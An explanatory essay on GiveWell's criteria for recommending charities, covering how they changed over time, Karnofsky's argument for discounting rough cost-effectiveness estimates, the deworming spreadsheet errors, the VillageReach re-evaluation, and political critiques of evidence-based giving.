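# GiveWell's four criteria for choosing charities: evidence, cost-effectiveness, room for more funding and transparency

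## The four criteria and how GiveWell revised them, 2009 to 2016

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that studies charities and recommends a handful of them to donors. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, both former hedge-fund analysts, started it in 2007 with $300,000 from former coworkers, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. They had belonged to a group of eight friends in finance who wanted to give money away well but could not find the information they needed. To be recommended as one of GiveWell's top charities, a charity must meet four criteria: it must have strong evidence that its program works, do a lot of good per dollar, have a real use for more money, and let GiveWell investigate it and publish the findings. In 2015 GiveWell directed over $100 million to charities that met these criteria. The criteria also exclude a great deal, and Karnofsky and his colleagues eventually built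 a second grantmaker on different principles. It was long known as Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving.

Donors in 2007 had little information to help them choose a charity. GiveWell's founders complained in their business plan that April, *The Case for the Clear Fund*, that rating sites such as Charity Navigator offered basic financial data and assumed that the less a charity spends on administration, the better. Even donors who accepted that assumption would have had to choose among 1,277 charities with the top rating. The founders had also telephoned charities to ask what they did with the money and what evidence they had that it helped anyone. Charities were used to sending out the budget from their tax return, which gives much less detail than the founders wanted, and they could not supply more when pressed. One executive accused Karnofsky of running a scam.

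Donors who looked at any figure mostly looked at the overhead ratio, the share of a charity's spending that goes on administration and fundraising rather than programs. In GiveWell's *The worst way to pick a charity* (2009), Karnofsky compared choosing a charity by this ratio to choosing a doctor by the percentage of revenue spent on medicine. Charities report the ratio themselves, under a vague definition, and the wish to keep it low discourages spending that a good program needs. A charity can also have a low ratio while running a program that doesn't change anyone's life. By the end of 2009, Charity Navigator and GuideStar, the two most prominent sources of such figures, had also agreed that donors needed something better.

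### The four questions

In its 2007 plan, GiveWell promised grants to charities with the most "proven, effective, scalable" approaches. By 2009 the wording was "proven, cost-effective, scalable, transparent". In a list of top-rated charities from about that time, GiveWell phrased these criteria as questions: is there evidence that the programs are effective, are they cost-effective, can the charity productively use additional funds, and does it share all this information openly? The fullest definitions are in *Our Criteria for Top Charities*, a page that GiveWell published in February 2016 and last updated in January 2020.

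To assess evidence of effectiveness, GiveWell first looks for a program that researchers have studied rigorously, ideally more than once, with benefits that should carry over to large populations. It then examines data from the charity to judge how closely its results in the field are likely to match those in the studies. For malaria bednets, the first step relies on the research showing that nets reduce child deaths, and the second on follow-up showing that the charity's nets reach households and that people sleep under them. Few programs pass the first step, and most that do are in health.

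Cost-effectiveness is the estimated good done per dollar, expressed in figures such as the cost per life saved. Around 2010 GiveWell put the cost at $200 to $1,000 per life saved for its two best international charities, compared with $10,000 per child served by the Nurse-Family Partnership, an American program of home visits by nurses. These are different kinds of benefit, but the criterion is useful for identifying gaps this large, and much less useful for fine distinctions. GiveWell wrote in *Our Criteria* (2012) that it placed limited weight on the estimates because they were approximate, while staying alert to extremely large differences. When the choice between two good charities was hard, GiveWell found it easier to distinguish them by strength of evidence and room for more funding.

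Room for more funding, which GiveWell at first called scalability, is about what extra donations would achieve. The 2016 definition counts only money beyond what the charity would raise without GiveWell's recommendation, and includes the value of the activities that money would fund.

GiveWell requires transparency because outsiders otherwise can't check whether a charity meets the other three criteria, though a secretive charity may do as much good as an open one. Charities have to accept an intensive investigation and public discussion of their record, including their failures. In 2007, the founders had noticed that few charities volunteered for this because the first to disclose would also be the first to show bad news. They hoped that large grants would make up for the embarrassment.

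### Screening 300 charities

In 2009 GiveWell had more than 300 charities on its list, too many to assess against all four criteria, so it used two shortcuts to decide which to examine more closely. A charity went forward if it had posted meaningful evaluations of its own work on its website, or if it worked on one of GiveWell's priority programs, which were aid programs with strong evidence behind them.

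In a comment that appears in GiveWell's *Our process*, a reader on an outside forum objected to both. He did not care whether a charity's evaluations were on its website, so long as the public could get them somehow. He also wrote that checking whether 75% of a charity's funding went to a list of approved programs tests whether the charity shares GiveWell's priorities, not whether it is cost-effective.

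GiveWell answered the first complaint mainly on practical grounds. Inquiries to a charity usually go to fundraising staff, and it takes a lot of correspondence to reach someone who knows what information exists. GiveWell could not do that for 300 charities. It could also check the shortcut, in a small way, against its first year, when it had corresponded at length with grant applicants. Five of them had earned at least two out of three stars, and the main evidence for all five was available on or through their websites. That is mildly reassuring, though the sample is small and includes only charities that chose to apply. GiveWell replied to the second complaint that a charity needed to meet only one of the shortcuts, so one with other priorities could still pass on the strength of its published evaluations.

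A charity that ran an unusual program and had good but unpublished evaluations would fail both shortcuts. GiveWell still rated such charities because it thought "not examined" would have been misleading. It notified every charity it rated and offered to look again if the information became available, so correcting a mistake was mostly up to the charity.

### Why a good program may not need money

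The founders saw early that dividing the lives a charity saved by its budget would not show how many lives each extra dollar would save. Because many costs are fixed, extra money may achieve more than the average suggests, but it may achieve less if the program is short of something other than money. GiveWell took this up properly in December 2009, in a series of blog posts that began with *An essential question that no one is asking charities*.

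Its first case was Smile Train, which pays doctors in developing countries to repair cleft lips and palates. GiveWell inferred from the charity's figures that the core program had "more money than doctors". Over half of Smile Train's funds went to research, grants to other organisations and free informational materials. The second case was Aravind, an Indian eye-care system that restores sight very cheaply. Its managers told GiveWell directly that the surgery did not need donations, because paying patients cover the cost of the free operations. Donations went to other things, such as spectacles and free food. In both cases, a donor who had correctly identified an excellent program would have ended up funding something else. Charities have a financial incentive to keep advertising their best program long after it has stopped needing money.

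GiveWell argued in *“Room for more funding” continued* (2009) that earmarking a gift usually fails to solve this problem, because a charity can offset the restricted gift by moving its unrestricted money elsewhere (fungibility).

Suppose a charity has $1 million in unrestricted donations. It spends $800,000 on surgery, which is enough to keep every surgeon it can find busy, and $200,000 on leaflets. A donor then gives $100,000 for surgery only. The charity spends the gift on surgery, as promised, but moves $100,000 of its own money from surgery to leaflets. The surgery budget is still $800,000 and the leaflet budget has risen to $300,000, so the gift has in effect paid for leaflets. If the gift were $900,000, the charity could move only its own $800,000 out of surgery, so the surgery budget would rise by $100,000. Whether that increase did any good would depend on finding more surgeons.

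GiveWell therefore held that restricting a gift works only if the gift exceeds the unrestricted money already in the program and the program can use more. It guessed that such cases were rare. It had charted the audited accounts of major international charities and found that most held a sizeable amount of unrestricted money, but it admitted that this did not rule out particular programs that depended almost entirely on restricted gifts.

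The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting under the post, thought the first condition too strong. In his view, some charities, perhaps half, surely do spend more on whatever donors earmark, even when they could undo the donors' choice. In the example, a charity that moved only $40,000 out of surgery would leave the program $60,000 better off. Another commenter replied that charities have no incentive to do this, since they can get nearly all the fundraising benefit of a popular program by spending just enough to advertise it credibly. Neither side had data, and Ord said he had no firsthand knowledge of such a charity. In a later post, *Room for more funding and fungibility*, GiveWell pointed to a fundraiser who had described restricted gifts to the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* as "an accounting issue". One fundraiser's remark does not show how common the practice is, but GiveWell's assumption seems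 safer for a small donor to a large charity. GiveWell's rule of thumb was that donors should find an organisation whose existing priorities they are comfortable with, and then give without restriction.

### Finding out what a charity would do with more

That rule requires the donor to judge the whole organisation. As GiveWell explained in *Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"*, it generally examined activities that made up more than half of a charity's budget. It also checked the accounts to see whether the charity was large enough to absorb substantial new money, whether its spending had been growing, and which programs had been expanding. Very low reserves suggested instability, and very high ones suggested that the charity was accumulating money it could not use. No single bad answer disqualified a charity, but these checks raised serious doubts about Smile Train and the Carter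 Center.

Asking charities about their plans worked badly. When GiveWell did so on its first grant application, charities said what they thought funders wanted to hear, and guessed wrong. GiveWell had more success asking charities that make grants to others for strong proposals they had turned down or underfunded for lack of money. The proposals had to be strong because a charity can reject most of what it receives and still be funding everything worth funding. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, shared its approved and rejected proposals, and GiveWell concluded in *Going deeper on “room for more funding”* that a lack of money was holding the charity back.

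GiveWell came to prefer scenario analysis, in which a charity states in advance what it would do at each level of total unrestricted funding. The model answer came from VillageReach, a health charity working in Mozambique that was then GiveWell's top-rated organisation. According to *VillageReach’s answer to the “room for more funding” question*, the charity had enough to restart its logistics project in one of two areas, and about $400,000 more would cover both for the next year. GiveWell would expect plans for further provinces if donations exceeded $1.5 million, and would probably suspend its recommendation if they exceeded $2.5 million within the year. These were only projections, but they covered all of the charity's unrestricted funding, so fungibility could not invalidate them, and GiveWell could later compare them with what had happened.

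In 2009 GiveWell did not yet insist on detailed answers about room for more funding. The Stop TB Partnership, which ranked second, reported a gap of about $10 million a year and gave examples of countries with thin drug stocks. GiveWell recommended it even though it offered no quantitative scenarios (GiveWell, 2009). By November 2011 GiveWell wrote that it had no clear understanding of Stop TB's room for more funding, partly because GiveWell had changed how it assessed this. GiveWell also applied the criterion to disaster relief. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, it concluded that the relief effort had no room for more funding, because the Japanese government could pay for the best response possible.

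### How the criteria changed in use

GiveWell began by asking charities for evidence that their work was effective. In its first year it reviewed 59 applications in global health and development, but few of the charities had in-house evidence that added much. Karnofsky (2012) recalled in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* that the convincing studies concerned programs such as bednet distribution and were already public. So in 2008 and 2009 GiveWell reviewed the research on aid programs itself, listed its priority programs and looked for charities that carried them out. It now relied less on a charity's own data, using it to check that the charity delivered the program properly. Later experience reinforced this approach. In *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2022), GiveWell wrote that it had never found highly rigorous evidence of improved lives in a charity's internal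 self-evaluation.

In February 2011 GiveWell also gave up its aim of covering many causes. Its 2007 plan had divided charities into seven causes, with one grant for each, because the founders did not want to decide for donors whether saving a life matters more than creating a job. But most donors followed GiveWell's top recommendations anyway, and its research on education and microfinance had brought in very little money. More urgently, VillageReach, the only charity its staff felt able to promote without reservation, had almost all the money it could use, so GiveWell was in danger of running out of good places to send donations. It began to measure its progress by the total room for more funding of its very best charities instead of the number of causes it covered. From then on it examined a few candidates in depth and often set a charity aside after the first phone call.

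By July 2012 Karnofsky expected to find no more top charities in the near future. Governments deliver many of the best-proven health programs, usually with support from large funders, and few charities focus on just one of these programs. When GiveWell asked charities what they would do with unrestricted money, the charities tended to ask what GiveWell would like to fund. Karnofsky used this as part of his case for relaxing the criteria in some of GiveWell's work.

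GiveWell's *Criteria and Summary of Process* (2014) describes the two resulting research tracks. For the Open Philanthropy Project, GiveWell was willing to consider political advocacy, scientific research and organisations with no track record, and it chose fields by their importance, their tractability and how little other funders were doing. For the traditional track, it listed three qualities: serving the global poor, a focus on evidence-backed programs, and thorough vetting with high transparency. Cost-effectiveness and room for more funding were not listed separately, but GiveWell still applied them in practice. At the end of 2013, it had stopped recommending the Against Malaria Foundation because the foundation was struggling to commit the money it already held. GiveWell restored the recommendation in 2014, once the foundation had committed most of that money. The 2016 page listed both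 criteria again.

By 2015, GiveWell's treatment of room for more funding had become much more elaborate. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was ready to give on a large scale, and GiveWell had to advise it how much to give each charity. The first million dollars to a charity can matter far more than the twentieth, so *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) ranked individual funding gaps as well as charities. A gap was "capacity-relevant" if filling it would help the organisation develop, for instance by expanding into a new country. Filling an "execution" gap would fund more of the same program, and these gaps had three levels. A charity with less than its Level 1 amount was more likely than not to run short of money in the coming year. With the Level 2 amount, the chance of running short was about 20%, and with Level 3 about 5%. GiveWell also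 wanted every top charity to receive at least $1 million, to encourage others to try to qualify.

The Against Malaria Foundation, for example, was negotiating net distributions worth $70.4 million and could expect to have $20.1 million available, which left a gap of $50.3 million. GiveWell classed the first $6.5 million of that gap as capacity-relevant, because it would pay for work in a fifth country, and the other $43.8 million as Execution Level 1. It then advised Good Ventures to spend about $44.4 million, starting from the top of the ranking. The other charities in the table are Deworm the World and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which both treat parasitic worm infections, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

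| Priority | Charity | Type of gap | Size ($ million) | Advised for Good Ventures ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deworm the World | Capacity-relevant | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 | Against Malaria Foundation | Capacity-relevant | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | GiveDirectly | Incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | SCI | Incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | GiveDirectly | Capacity-relevant | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 2 | Deworm the World | Execution Level 2, possibly capacity-relevant | 3.2 | 3.2 |
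| 2 | Against Malaria Foundation | Execution Level 1 | 43.8 | 16.3 |
| 3 | SCI | Execution Level 1 | 4.9 | 0 |

Deworm the World tied for first on the value of its program but came third in the advice to individual donors, because Good Ventures would already have filled its most urgent gaps. These rankings relied heavily on judgement, despite the decimal places. GiveWell estimated that bednets did about ten times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, yet it ranked GiveDirectly's growth funding level with the bulk of the bednet money. The Against Malaria Foundation's $50.3 million also depended on deals it had yet to close, and it had reached no new distribution agreements in 2015. GiveWell called the funding a good but risky bet.

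GiveWell explained most clearly on its 2016 criteria page whom the criteria were for. Someone who takes the time to know an organisation and its field can make an informed judgement without evidence from many trials. GiveWell wrote for donors who do not have that time, so it looked for charities whose merit they could verify fairly easily. It had already written of "casual" donors on its 2012 page. Because the criteria were meant for these donors, they are narrower than they first appear, and GiveWell stated on the 2016 page that its top charities were not the only great ones.

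Two months later GiveWell changed how it planned to find more top charities. At the start of 2016 it had asked staff and a few followers to predict which charities would become top charities if investigated. It then talked to several of the likeliest and came away pessimistic. *Why GiveWell is rethinking its approach* (Cheney, 2016), an article on the development news site Devex, reports a post in which GiveWell's Natalie Crispin wrote that deep investigation of the most promising existing charities had "limited promise". GiveWell would put more effort into early funding for new organisations, research on programs that still lacked enough evidence, and better monitoring, in the hope of new top charities in 2017 or 2018. This became its program of Incubation Grants. GiveWell still found existing charities to support before the end of 2016, adding the deworming programs of Sightsavers and the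 END Fund to its lists and recommending the Malaria Consortium for its work on preventive malaria drugs.

With those additions, GiveWell also loosened its 2009 rule of judging whole organisations, since it now recommended single programs within larger charities. It kept the four criteria for longer, and it never went back to the overhead ratio. *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2021) still listed evidence of effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, transparency and room for more funding, and GiveWell did not add more precise tests for top charities until August 2022.

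## The case for preferring strong evidence

Donors who share GiveWell's preference for strong evidence will sometimes pass over a charity that might do a hundred times as much good, because the evidence for it is weak. Karnofsky defended the preference in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He accepted that donors should aim for the highest expected value, which is the average of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. But he argued that a rough estimate of expected value, taken literally, is a bad guide to the actual expected value.

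### Ranking charities by rough estimates

Karnofsky was arguing against donors who rank charities by estimates of the good each does per dollar. These donors admit that the estimates are very rough but use them because each is as likely to be too low as too high. His first example came from Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Crouch had argued in 2010 that Deworm the World was worth recommending for its deworming work alone, which took 74% of its spending. A published estimate put deworming at $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), or lost year of healthy life. If the other 26% of spending achieved nothing, the cost would rise only to $4.60 per DALY, still slightly better than the most favourable figure for treating tuberculosis. Crouch concluded that nobody needed to find out what the other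 26% achieved.

Karnofsky objected that this way of choosing never rewards anyone for finding out more. Suppose a man can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but he makes a wild guess that $1,000 spent on medical research would save two lives. By this reasoning, he should let the child drown. Charities would also have every incentive to advertise a program with a high published cost-effectiveness estimate and disclose nothing else, since the details could only lower the estimate. The case for strong evidence therefore partly supports GiveWell's transparency criterion.

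His simplest example was a choice between two restaurants. A new one has 3 online reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more, despite its lower average. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. The same rule would lower the new restaurant's average to 3.97 and the older one's to 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what one believes before seeing the evidence about a particular case.

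### The adjustment

Charities have no review counts, so Karnofsky used the estimate error, meaning the spread of possible mistakes around an estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best guess is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted in inverse proportion to its variance (the square of its standard deviation).

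Suppose the prior has a mean of 0, the value for a typical charity, and a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate of 10 has an error with a standard deviation of 1, it gets the same weight as the prior, and the adjusted value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the estimate gets a hundredth of the prior's weight, and the adjusted value is about 0.1.

Karnofsky thought that the error in a back-of-the-envelope estimate is about as large as the estimate itself: if the estimate is X, the truth could easily be 0 or 2X. The adjusted value is then

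X / (X² + 1)

which is 0.5 when X = 1 and 10/101, or about 0.1, when X = 10. Above X = 1, a higher estimate is worse news. Some readers found this absurd, but Karnofsky thought it matched how people react to extravagant figures. If he had calculated that bednets save a life for $0.0001, he would have assumed that he had made a mistake.

The formula also deals with Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. If preventing the harm is worth X and a donor gives the threat a 0.01% chance of being real, the expected value of paying is 0.0001X. That value grows without limit as the threat does, so a large enough threat always justifies paying. Under Karnofsky's formula, the value instead shrinks towards zero as the threat grows. He concluded that donors who cut a rough estimate by 90% or even 99.99% "to be conservative"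 may still not have cut it enough.

In November 2011 Karnofsky extended the model in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. If K independent estimates, each as rough as the first, all come to X, the error of their average falls to X/√K and the adjusted value becomes

KX / (K + X²)

One estimate of 2 gives an adjusted value of 0.4, but four independent estimates of 2 give 8/8, or 1.0.

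| Independent estimates (K) | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.0 |

The adjusted value can never exceed X, so a charity with a low estimate is a poor choice however good its evidence. This is the reason for a minimum bar on cost-effectiveness, which one commenter put at roughly $1,000 per life saved for GiveWell's health charities. Above that bar, a donor who has only a single rough estimate for each charity gains nothing by choosing one with a higher estimate, as the top row of the table shows, but gains a lot from more evidence. The size of the estimate matters most only when evidence is plentiful. GiveWell therefore looked for charities that met the minimum and concentrated on checking them.

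Karnofsky warned that a second formal estimate is rarely independent, because it tends to reuse the same data and simplifications. He preferred to examine a charity from different angles and look for facts that might contradict its story.

The prior is the weakest part of the argument. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score on its site, but nobody knows how much good the average charity does, or whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities or with all charities. David Barry, commenting on the August post, showed how much the choice of prior matters. He started from a published figure of $100 per life saved and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical charity needs about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by a factor of ten, it needs $260. Barry later noticed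 that he had ignored the error in the published figure, but his point about the prior stands.

Karnofsky declined to put a number on his own prior. He preferred to present it openly as an intuition, though he admitted that going with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants. This is awkward for GiveWell, which asks charities to show their working. He said he trusted his intuitions more than the mathematics, which he offered to illustrate his views, not to prove them.

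### The thin-tail objection

The sharpest criticism in the comments on the November post came from the researcher Carl Shulman. He argued that a normal prior has a very thin tail, so the chance that a charity lies more than seven standard deviations above the mean is one in hundreds of billions. Someone with this prior could never believe that a charity was 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, because fraud or error would always be a more likely explanation. Yet some efforts have done exceptional good, such as smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution, which spread high-yield crops through poor countries.

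Shulman also pointed out a strange consequence of being certain that no charity can do an immense amount of good per dollar. For a few million dollars a year, astronomers had found and checked 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause a mass extinction. If humanity has a long future, work that protects it does that much good. Someone with that certainty would have to conclude, purely from a belief about charities, that humanity has no long future.

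Toby Ord agreed that the tail was too thin. He thought this was also true of a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the good done follows a bell curve and charities differ by multiples. The philosopher Nick Beckstead found Karnofsky's prior fairly reasonable for health charities in the developing world, but not for charities in general. He doubted that the analysis could show that work to prevent human extinction is less cost-effective than global health work.

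Karnofsky conceded that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable and that he had used it to keep the illustration simple. He thought a log-normal prior was quite defensible, with the same formulas applied to the logarithms. He believed that most priors with heavier tails would lead to the same broad conclusions, as long as the chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, but he had not proved this. He also argued from experience that rough calculations would have predicted enormous value for many actions, few of which had worked out. This is a fair answer to the Green Revolution example, which Shulman picked with hindsight, but it is less convincing for asteroid tracking, because the risk and the remedy were well understood.

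Much of the disagreement is about the error rather than the prior. Ord doubted that the error grows as fast as the estimate, and suggested setting it to half the estimate or to the estimate's square root. With half, the adjusted value still peaks, at 1.0 when X = 2, and then falls. With the square root, it becomes X/(X + 1), which rises with X but never exceeds 1. Karnofsky replied that the error has to grow in proportion to the estimate if every rough estimate is to have the same chance of being worthless, which seemed right to him for calculations of this kind.

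Suppose that one standard deviation of a log-normal prior is a factor of three, and that a rough calculation makes a charity look 27 times as good as a typical one, or three standard deviations better. If the calculation could easily be out by a factor of three, adjusting for the prior halves the three standard deviations to 1.5, which gives a median of about 5 times as good as the typical charity. The average is higher, at about 7, because the possible values stretch further upwards than downwards. This charity is therefore a better bet than one known for certain to be 3 times as good as the typical charity. If the calculation could instead easily be out by a factor of 27, or three standard deviations, as Karnofsky assumed, the average drops to about 2.4 and the charity known to be 3 times as good is the better bet.

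When two charities have the same high estimate, the one with better evidence is the better choice, whether or not the tail is thin. GiveWell goes further and prefers good evidence of a large benefit to weak evidence of a far larger one. That stronger preference is justified only if the error grows quickly with the size of the claim.

### The errors in the deworming estimate

The $3.40 in Crouch's argument came from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a report by the World Bank, the World Health Organization and others. DCP2 estimated that treating soil-transmitted worms cost $3.41 per DALY, making it the second most cost-effective health program in the report. Ranking that high on a long list is a reason to doubt the estimate. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) links Karnofsky's argument to the optimizer's curse, which means that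 anyone who picks the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high.

GiveWell spent months corresponding with six scholars before it obtained the spreadsheet behind the deworming estimate. The spreadsheet contained five errors, which GiveWell reported in September 2011 in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*. Correcting them raised the estimated cost about 96-fold, from $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY. The researchers who produced the estimate confirmed the major errors.

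Nearly all of the supposed benefit came from curing one symptom of one infection, the lasting cognitive impairment that roundworm can cause in children. Three of the errors inflated it:

- The published tables of disability weights, which rate severity from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), had swapped two entries. The impairment therefore had a weight of 0.463, close to that of blindness, when it should have had 0.024.
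- The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of the impairment as having it, although only about 5% did.
- It applied a number of cases meant for a million children to a group of 208,530, which overstated how common they were by a further factor of about five.

The other two errors concerned whipworm. A simple check against the official total would have revealed a problem, since the spreadsheet's figures implied that roundworm caused about 11.2 million DALYs a year among Latin American children aged 5 to 14, whereas the official total for that group was 31,000.

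Crouch had allowed for a quarter of the charity's money being wasted, but the figure he started from was wrong by a factor of nearly 100. His discount looked cautious but was far too small, which supported Karnofsky's argument. GiveWell also had a second estimate from another study, which put the cost at $280 per DALY. GiveWell had cited the DCP2 figures itself in the past, and it now became much more reluctant to give any weight to estimates it couldn't check.

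Crouch called the research extremely valuable but disputed that conclusion. He thought errors in one source were a reason to do more and better cost-effectiveness research, not to rely on it less. He added that GiveWell had looked for errors that made deworming look better, and might have found errors in the opposite direction if it had looked as hard for them. Beckstead said that before GiveWell's post he might have been 97% sure that another highly rated DCP2 estimate would not be wrong by a factor of 100 through simple mistakes, and that he was now 90% sure. He thought the estimates were still reliable enough to be useful.

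Beckstead seems right that this case can't discredit the whole report. GiveWell had picked this figure partly because it looked too good, so the size of the error doesn't show how accurate the report's other figures are. GiveWell's own best estimate for deworming was $30 to $80 per DALY, well below the corrected figure, partly because it counted long-term benefits, which critics later disputed. This check also hadn't caught every error. In January 2013 GiveWell published an account by an outside reader who had worked through the spreadsheets behind its estimates and found a couple more, one of them in the DCP2 spreadsheet.

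### VillageReach

VillageReach, GiveWell's top recommendation, was a harder test of its position. The charity ran a pilot project from April 2002 to March 2007 in Cabo Delgado, a province in northern Mozambique. Health workers there had been travelling to a warehouse to collect vaccines, sometimes closing their clinics to do so, and the vaccines often ran out. VillageReach sent teams to the clinics every month with vaccines and supplies, and installed reliable refrigerators. A 2008 evaluation found that the share of clinics that had run out of at least one vaccine fell from almost 80% in 2004 to under 1% in 2006. VillageReach later reported that vaccination coverage had risen from 68% to 95%.

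GiveWell made VillageReach its top-rated charity in July 2009. In its announcement, VillageReach (2009) called it refreshing to be asked about more than its overhead ratio. That December, the charity still lacked $400,000 for the coming year. GiveWell expected it to need another $1.2 million for the full three years, and then about $1 million a year to expand into more provinces. By November 2011, donors had given VillageReach more than $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation. That month, GiveWell ranked other charities above it because it had no short-term need for money.

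In September 2011 GiveWell asked VillageReach for the raw data behind the chart of vaccine shortages. It hadn't asked in 2009, but said it had since learned to do so from incidents such as the deworming errors. The data broadly matched the chart, but many clinics had no records for some months, and in 2006, the best year, the gaps were substantial for nearly half the year. VillageReach's teams recorded stocks when they made deliveries, so they had probably not reached the clinics with no records, and those clinics were more likely to have run out. VillageReach answered that the main cause of the gaps was impassable roads, and that vaccines usually got through by other means or a few days late. GiveWell (2012) also found that, on average, 53% of clinics had been short of a vaccine before February 2005, well below the "almost 80%" in the evaluation. GiveWell still thought the chart held up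 fairly well.

The neighbouring province of Niassa was a bigger problem. The evaluation had used it as a comparison because VillageReach did not work there during the pilot, and had found that vaccination rose less there than in Cabo Delgado. Newer survey data showed a larger rise in Niassa, closer to Cabo Delgado's. Vaccination stayed flat in most other provinces, which counts in VillageReach's favour, but something other than VillageReach had clearly raised it in Niassa.

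GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* discusses what else might have raised vaccination rates in Niassa and Cabo Delgado. Around 2000, foreign donors had begun paying into common funds that gave Mozambique's health authorities more freedom to choose their priorities, and the two provinces may have spent more of this money on vaccination. Irish Aid and the World Bank had also increased their support for vaccination in Niassa, though GiveWell found no sign of similar support in Cabo Delgado. VillageReach deserves less credit if the common funds caused both rises, but it may still have caused the one in Cabo Delgado if Irish Aid and the World Bank caused the one in Niassa.

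After the pilot, the government let the province return to the old system of collection, which might have shown whether the deliveries had raised coverage. VillageReach's own survey in 2010 found that 89% of one-year-olds had received all their vaccines, about the same as in 2008, which suggests that the deliveries had mattered little. But a national survey in 2011 found a marked fall in Cabo Delgado while coverage rose in Niassa, which suggests that they had mattered a lot. VillageReach pointed out that 20 new health centres and several vaccination campaigns could have kept coverage up. GiveWell then looked for people who remembered the period, but its *Investigation of alternative hypotheses for vaccination coverage increases during VillageReach's pilot project* (2013) reports that this added little to GiveWell's understanding, possibly because so much time had passed.

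In June 2013 GiveWell described the evidence that VillageReach's pilot had saved lives cost-effectively as "suggestive but not conclusive". The expansion that donors had paid for was also doing worse than expected. VillageReach had planned to work in eight provinces but was working in four. Vaccination rates in those four were already fairly high, and deliveries had been irregular.

GiveWell's mistake was in judging the evidence of effectiveness. Nobody doubted that vaccines save lives, but GiveWell had been too confident that VillageReach was the reason more children received them. The cost-effectiveness estimate depended on that judgement, and by 2013 GiveWell had lost confidence in the estimate too. Karnofsky's model helps to explain the mistake. In 2009, GiveWell had relied heavily on the fall in vaccine shortages and on a report that other charities had done little on vaccination in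 the province. Both pieces of information came from VillageReach, so they were less independent than they looked.

The failure came to light because VillageReach was transparent, sharing its raw data and speaking openly about its setbacks. But GiveWell did not have permission to publish the data, so outsiders could not repeat its analysis. Transparency also helps only if someone asks the right question. The rise in Niassa was visible in the chart GiveWell reproduced in 2009, but GiveWell has no record of asking about it then. One donor did ask before making a gift late that year, and VillageReach replied that Mozambique was still recovering from civil war and floods.

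GiveWell wrote in 2012 that it was seriously considering recommending further donations to VillageReach because the charity had been so honest about its difficulties, but it never made that recommendation.

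## Critics of the criteria and GiveWell's answers

GiveWell found its mistake about VillageReach by applying its own criteria more strictly, but outside critics have objected to the criteria themselves. In 2015 the magazine *Boston Review* held a forum on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time and often follow GiveWell's recommendations. The philosopher Peter Singer opened the forum with an essay in favour of the movement. Several economists and political theorists replied that donors who rely on measured results will neglect politics.

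### Politics and institutions

The economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that anyone could precisely measure the social value of a donated dollar. He wrote that economic development is the best way to lift people out of poverty. If development depends on political institutions, as some economists think, a watchdog such as Amnesty International may be essential. But nobody can measure a charity's effect on growth, so a donor who insists on measurement will not choose Amnesty. Acemoglu also worried that when charities take over services people expect from the state, citizens have less reason to trust their government or monitor it.

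Angus Deaton argued in 2015, months before he won the Nobel prize in economics, that the experiments behind GiveWell's figures measured only immediate effects and missed wider, unintended ones. He thought children die because governments neglect health systems, not for lack of a few thousand dollars, and that aid can make such governments less dependent on their citizens. He added that official aid agencies use the same evidence as GiveWell and have far more money, but have not ended poverty.

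Deaton's example was Rwanda. He accused its president, Paul Kagame, of "farming" children by keeping more of them alive in exchange for foreign support of an oppressive regime. Rwanda's health minister, Agnes Binagwaho, replied in *Angus Deaton's Cartoonish Moral Calculus* (2015) that all Rwandans had access to health insurance and that maternal mortality had fallen at an unprecedented rate. Her examples count against the idea that aid leaves health systems weak, but they don't settle whether aid helped keep Kagame in power.

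Emily Clough (2015), in *Effective altruism's political blind spot*, argued that randomised trials often miss harm to institutions. A trial might show that a charity's clinic helps its patients but miss that the state clinic nearby gets worse for everyone else. Qian and Deserranno, in *Aid Crowdout*, have since found some evidence of such harm in rural Uganda, where a large charity had entered poor villages at random. Where a government health worker was already present, the charity's arrival reduced the total amount of health care. The decline was sharpest where the charity hired that worker, and infant mortality rose there. In villages with no health worker, the charity increased services and infant mortality fell.

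Clough's concern is therefore well founded for charities that duplicate a state service, but much less so for those that fill a gap. The study also shows that a randomised trial can detect harm to institutions if researchers measure services across a whole village. GiveWell's charities mostly deliver a single item, such as nets or pills, rather than run general clinics, but they could still draw staff away from government work. GiveWell's *Qualitative Assessments of Top Charities* (2020) lists effects on the local market for talent among the factors its cost-effectiveness model omits.

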